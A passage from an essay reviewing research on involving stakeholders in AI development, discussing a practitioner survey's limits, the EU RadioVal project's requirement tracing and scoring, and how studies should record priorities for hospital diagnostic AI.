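Companies mostly involved typical users (58 per cent) and outside experts in the system's field (23 per cent), mainly through prototype and usability testing. Eight of the ten interviewees said that most outside involvement came late, and none had worked out a system's purpose with its users or other affected people. A patient who tries out a hospital's nearly finished diagnostic system can get a confusing screen changed, but it is too late to ask whether the hospital should use AI for diagnosis.

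Other research also found that developers usually involve stakeholders late. *Participatory AI* (2025) cites an earlier study in which most participation came after developers had made the core design decisions. Deng and colleagues found that users have helped test AI products more often since 2023, but still mostly late and through intermediaries such as user researchers.

Kallina and colleagues conclude that current practice largely fails to make AI more responsible. I think this is too sweeping, because they count the wish to understand stakeholders' needs and concerns as a commercial motive. A supplier that fixes a misleading alert to keep a hospital's business also protects patients. The motive matters more when commercial and stakeholder interests conflict. One interviewee had found serious risks to a vulnerable group, but the company's managers worried only about its reputation. Eight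 of the ten interviewees said that what stakeholders wanted could conflict with commercial interests, and seven said it could conflict with the beliefs of managers or colleagues.

Kallina and colleagues also claim that whether a system affected a group made no difference to whether developers involved that group. Their data can't establish this. Judging by the percentages, developers involved the public in 3 of the 37 systems they expected to affect it, and in 2 of the other 93. The difference is not statistically significant, but with only five cases, the test could easily miss a real difference. It is more useful to know that developers left the public out of 34 of the 37 systems they expected to affect it.

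### How far to trust the practitioner sample

Ninety-nine of the 130 participants came from Prolific, a website that recruits people for paid studies. The researchers could not filter for AI practitioners there, so they selected people with related skills and asked about their AI experience. About three quarters of the sample had worked on AI systems for three years or less, so some may not have known whom senior colleagues had consulted before a project began. The sample was also 84 per cent European and 82 per cent male.

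The researchers mentioned stakeholder involvement when recruiting, which probably attracted people interested in it and made the practice look more common than it is. They don't give the survey's date, but they consulted Prolific's website in June 2023, so the answers may be several years old.

The percentages are therefore rough. The general pattern is more credible because Deng and colleagues found a similar one in their review of 161 studies. Several of these researchers work at Microsoft, so they have little reason to exaggerate the industry's failings.

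### From a need to a test

To act on stakeholders' answers, a project has to turn them into something engineers can build and check. *Integrating Participatory Social Innovation Into Requirements Engineering for AI Health Care Solutions* (Dantas, Cabrita and colleagues, 2026) describes how the EU-funded project RadioVal did this. RadioVal is testing AI that uses breast scans to predict how well chemotherapy before surgery will work.

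The project drew requirements from its grant agreement, from the law, and from surveys, focus groups, workshops and interviews with 148 participants. Each requirement's record listed its identifier, description, source, rationale, priority, author, status and change history. Anyone who thought the requirement's author had misunderstood a doctor's remark could check the source.

The team then checked the requirements in three ways. Validation tests whether a requirement captures what stakeholders meant. Mapping links it to technical requirements, so the team can see which needs nobody has addressed. Verification tests whether the finished system meets those technical requirements.

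The article's worked example is medigan, a software library of AI models that generate artificial medical images for training other AI systems. *medigan* (Osuala, Skorupko and colleagues, 2023) lists 22 user requirements and the design decision made in response to each. The table traces one of these requirements alongside an invented hospital example. The verification steps in both examples are illustrative.

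| Stage | medigan | Hospital |
|---|---|---|
| Need | Users want every model to work as designed | Patients want a doctor to reconsider a doubtful result |
| Requirement | The library tests every model automatically and reports the results | The hospital answers every appeal within ten days |
| Technical requirement | Every change to the main code triggers tests of all models and core functions | The system records each appeal, assigns it to a named doctor and sends a reminder after seven days |
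| Verification | Add a faulty model to a test copy and check that the report flags it | Submit test appeals and check the records, assignments and reminders |

A system can pass verification without meeting stakeholders' needs. The medigan tests could show that a model runs, but not that its images help train a better diagnostic system. A hospital could answer every appeal within nine days by rejecting them all. The team therefore has to take the working system back to the stakeholders, which is why Dantas and colleagues recommend repeating validation during prototype testing.

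The medigan example is only modest evidence for RadioVal's method. Dantas and colleagues say the library's development followed the method, but Osuala and colleagues say they gathered the requirements from members of another EU project, EuCanImage. In addition, the users were researchers and AI developers, who could state their needs in technical terms. The article gives no comparable example of a patient's need traced to a test.

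Stakeholders influenced RadioVal's list. The team substantially revised the content or priority of 116 requirements after the workshops. The article doesn't report how many requirements the project has fulfilled, so it is unclear how much the workshops changed the tools themselves.

### How RadioVal handled conflicts

The team cut 218 requirements to 184 by merging duplicates and rejecting requirements that were out of scope or infeasible. Five experts from the project then rated each remaining requirement as "must have" (2 points), "should have" (1), "could have" (0) or "will not have" (−1). Requirements that averaged at least 1.5 became must-haves, and those that averaged 0.5 to 1.4 became should-haves.

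The experts agreed completely on 76 of the 184 requirements. They disagreed most about a requirement to prevent racial bias in the algorithm's predictions for patients. Three called it a must-have because such bias is wrong. The other two called it a could-have because the available training data lacked information on race. The average score was 1.2, which made it a should-have under the project's rule.

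This average combines scores for importance and feasibility. Nobody had argued that racial bias was unimportant, and the lack of data does not make it less important. Separate scores would have shown that the problem was serious but that the team could not yet measure it. The team could then have looked for better data, or warned doctors that nobody knew how well the tool worked for different groups. The requirement is also too vague to verify, because "prevented" sets no limit on how far error rates may differ between groups.

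Patients took part in the focus groups and workshops but not in the scoring, because the requirements were in technical language. An expert who had worked on the earlier activities was there to preserve the patients' perspective. Dantas and colleagues accept that this can't replace patients' own votes. A plain-language version of the requirements would have let patients judge importance without having to judge feasibility.

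The project's existing commitments also limited what stakeholders could change. All 44 requirements from the grant agreement became must-haves or should-haves, compared with 77 of the 125 accepted stakeholder requirements. Polish patients asked for information about further care and possible clinical trials. The team considered this valuable but rated it "will not have" because the project lacked the resources.

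It is reasonable for a project to deliver what its funder paid for, which is a reason to consult people before signing the contract. *The urban right to AI* (2026) similarly argues that, in cities, participation should be part of commissioning and procurement. It also warns that organisations can adopt the suggestions they like while keeping control of the agenda. A hospital buying a diagnostic system has the most influence before it chooses a supplier, so it should put patients' requirements in the call for bids.

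### Combining importance with cost

Suppose a hospital has €100,000 for improvements. Patients rate the importance of four features from 1 to 9, and engineers estimate the costs.

| Feature | Importance | Cost |
|---|---|---|
| Appeal route | 9 | €90,000 |
| Bias testing | 8 | €50,000 |
| Override for doctors | 7 | €40,000 |
| Explanations | 5 | €10,000 |

If the hospital works down the list and buys whatever it can still afford, it gets the appeal route and the explanations, which have a combined importance of 14. It could instead skip the appeal route and buy the other three features, which have a combined importance of 20.

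The second choice leaves out what patients wanted most, although its ratings add up to a higher total. Adding the ratings assumes that patients would rather have two features rated 5 than one rated 9, and nobody asked them that. The hospital should first ask them whether the appeal route is a must-have, as the screening criteria are in the digital health scoring tool.

It should also question the cost. A phone line to a nurse who can arrange a second reading might cost €10,000, which would leave enough for bias testing and the override. The patients would have to rate this version, since they gave the 9 to a different one.

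Patients are the best judges of what matters to them, and engineers usually know more about costs. But "infeasible" often means "too expensive for the current budget", and managers set the budget. If engineers remove the items they consider infeasible, nobody has to defend that decision to the patients.

### Vague items, missing owners and old priorities

Vague items often keep developers from using a ranking. More than 100 of the studies that Deng and colleagues reviewed found tools or guidance for responsible AI too abstract for practical use. If developers have to supply the details themselves, the patients may no longer recognise what they voted for.

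Even a precise requirement needs someone to carry it out. Deng and colleagues report unclear responsibility for documentation and a general shortage of staff and time for responsible AI. The title of *Accessibility people, you go work on that thing of yours over there* (2025), an interview study at a large technology company, suggests how easily others can leave a concern to one specialist team. RadioVal recorded a responsible partner, a status and the reason for that status for each requirement it tracked. The person responsible also needs authority. In the survey by Kallina and colleagues, 35 per cent of practitioners said that top executives helped decide which stakeholders to involve, but only 14 per cent said this of an ethics lead.

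Priorities also become outdated. RadioVal's published list dates from August 2024, almost two years before the article appeared, and Dantas and colleagues accept that it may change. A new scanner or a different mix of patients can make a model less accurate, so a check that seemed minor during development may become urgent. RadioVal's tracker covers only must-haves and should-haves, so the team could miss it if one of the 48 lower-priority stakeholder requirements became important or feasible.

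Changes in the law can alter priorities too. In June 2026, the European Parliament approved changes to the EU's AI Act. Its press release, *AI Act* (2026), presents them as simplification that keeps the law's main provisions. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, argues that they mostly provided more time. A later deadline makes a requirement less urgent but no less important, so a study that combined urgency and importance into a single priority could not be updated properly.

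### The developers' side

Developers have good reasons not to treat a ranking as binding. If the law requires a safety assessment, a hospital can't skip it because patients ranked it last. RadioVal's experts disagreed about the clinical evaluations required for certification as a medical device, partly because certification was almost certainly outside the project's scope. A lawyer should decide whether such a duty applies yet, and once it does, stakeholders' rankings should not override it. Stakeholders can still influence how the hospital complies, or ask for more than the law requires.

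Participants may also lack information about costs, security weaknesses or the needs of other users, and OpenAI gave similar reasons for keeping the final decision on its chatbot rules. Deng and colleagues report that privacy and compliance rules made it hard for healthcare developers to share internal data with clinicians. Experts are expensive and short of time, and limits on collecting demographic data make it harder to recruit people from marginalised groups. But some of this information can be shared safely. For example, a hospital could show patients a system's error rates and costs without revealing anyone's records.

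Stakeholders also disagree among themselves. In RadioVal's focus groups, younger and older breast cancer patients had quite different needs, so no list could have given both groups everything they wanted.

Kallina and colleagues want the law to require companies to involve affected people from the start. Their data suggest that such a law would have to be specific. Legal teams took part in 59 per cent of projects in regulated industries and 29 per cent of the others, but the public rarely took part in either (3 and 5 per cent). Companies seem to bring in the people they need for compliance, so a general duty to manage risks might lead them to involve more lawyers without involving more of the people affected, such as patients.

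### What a study should record

Developers can use a ranking more easily, and revise it later, if the study records the following for each item:

- the exact wording that participants rated, where the item came from, and any later changes
- who took part and how the researchers recruited them, which *RelAItionship Building* (2025) aims to help AI projects document in a standard way
- each group's ratings and reasons, including those of people who disagreed
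- separate judgements of importance, urgency, cost and feasibility, with the date and who made each one
- any legal duty, and when it applies
- the technical requirement, the test, the result that counts as a pass, and the person responsible
- the decision and the reason for it, even if the developers rejected the item
- a date for the next review, and events that should trigger an earlier one, such as a new model, a new group of patients or a serious error.

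The hospital could repeat only part of the study at each review. If a supplier replaced the model, the hospital could rerun the tests and ask stakeholders again only about the items the change affected. It could use the reasons for past rejections to choose which decisions to reopen. RadioVal turned down the Polish patients' request because it lacked the resources, so a hospital that already has staff to advise patients on clinical trials could reasonably grant it.
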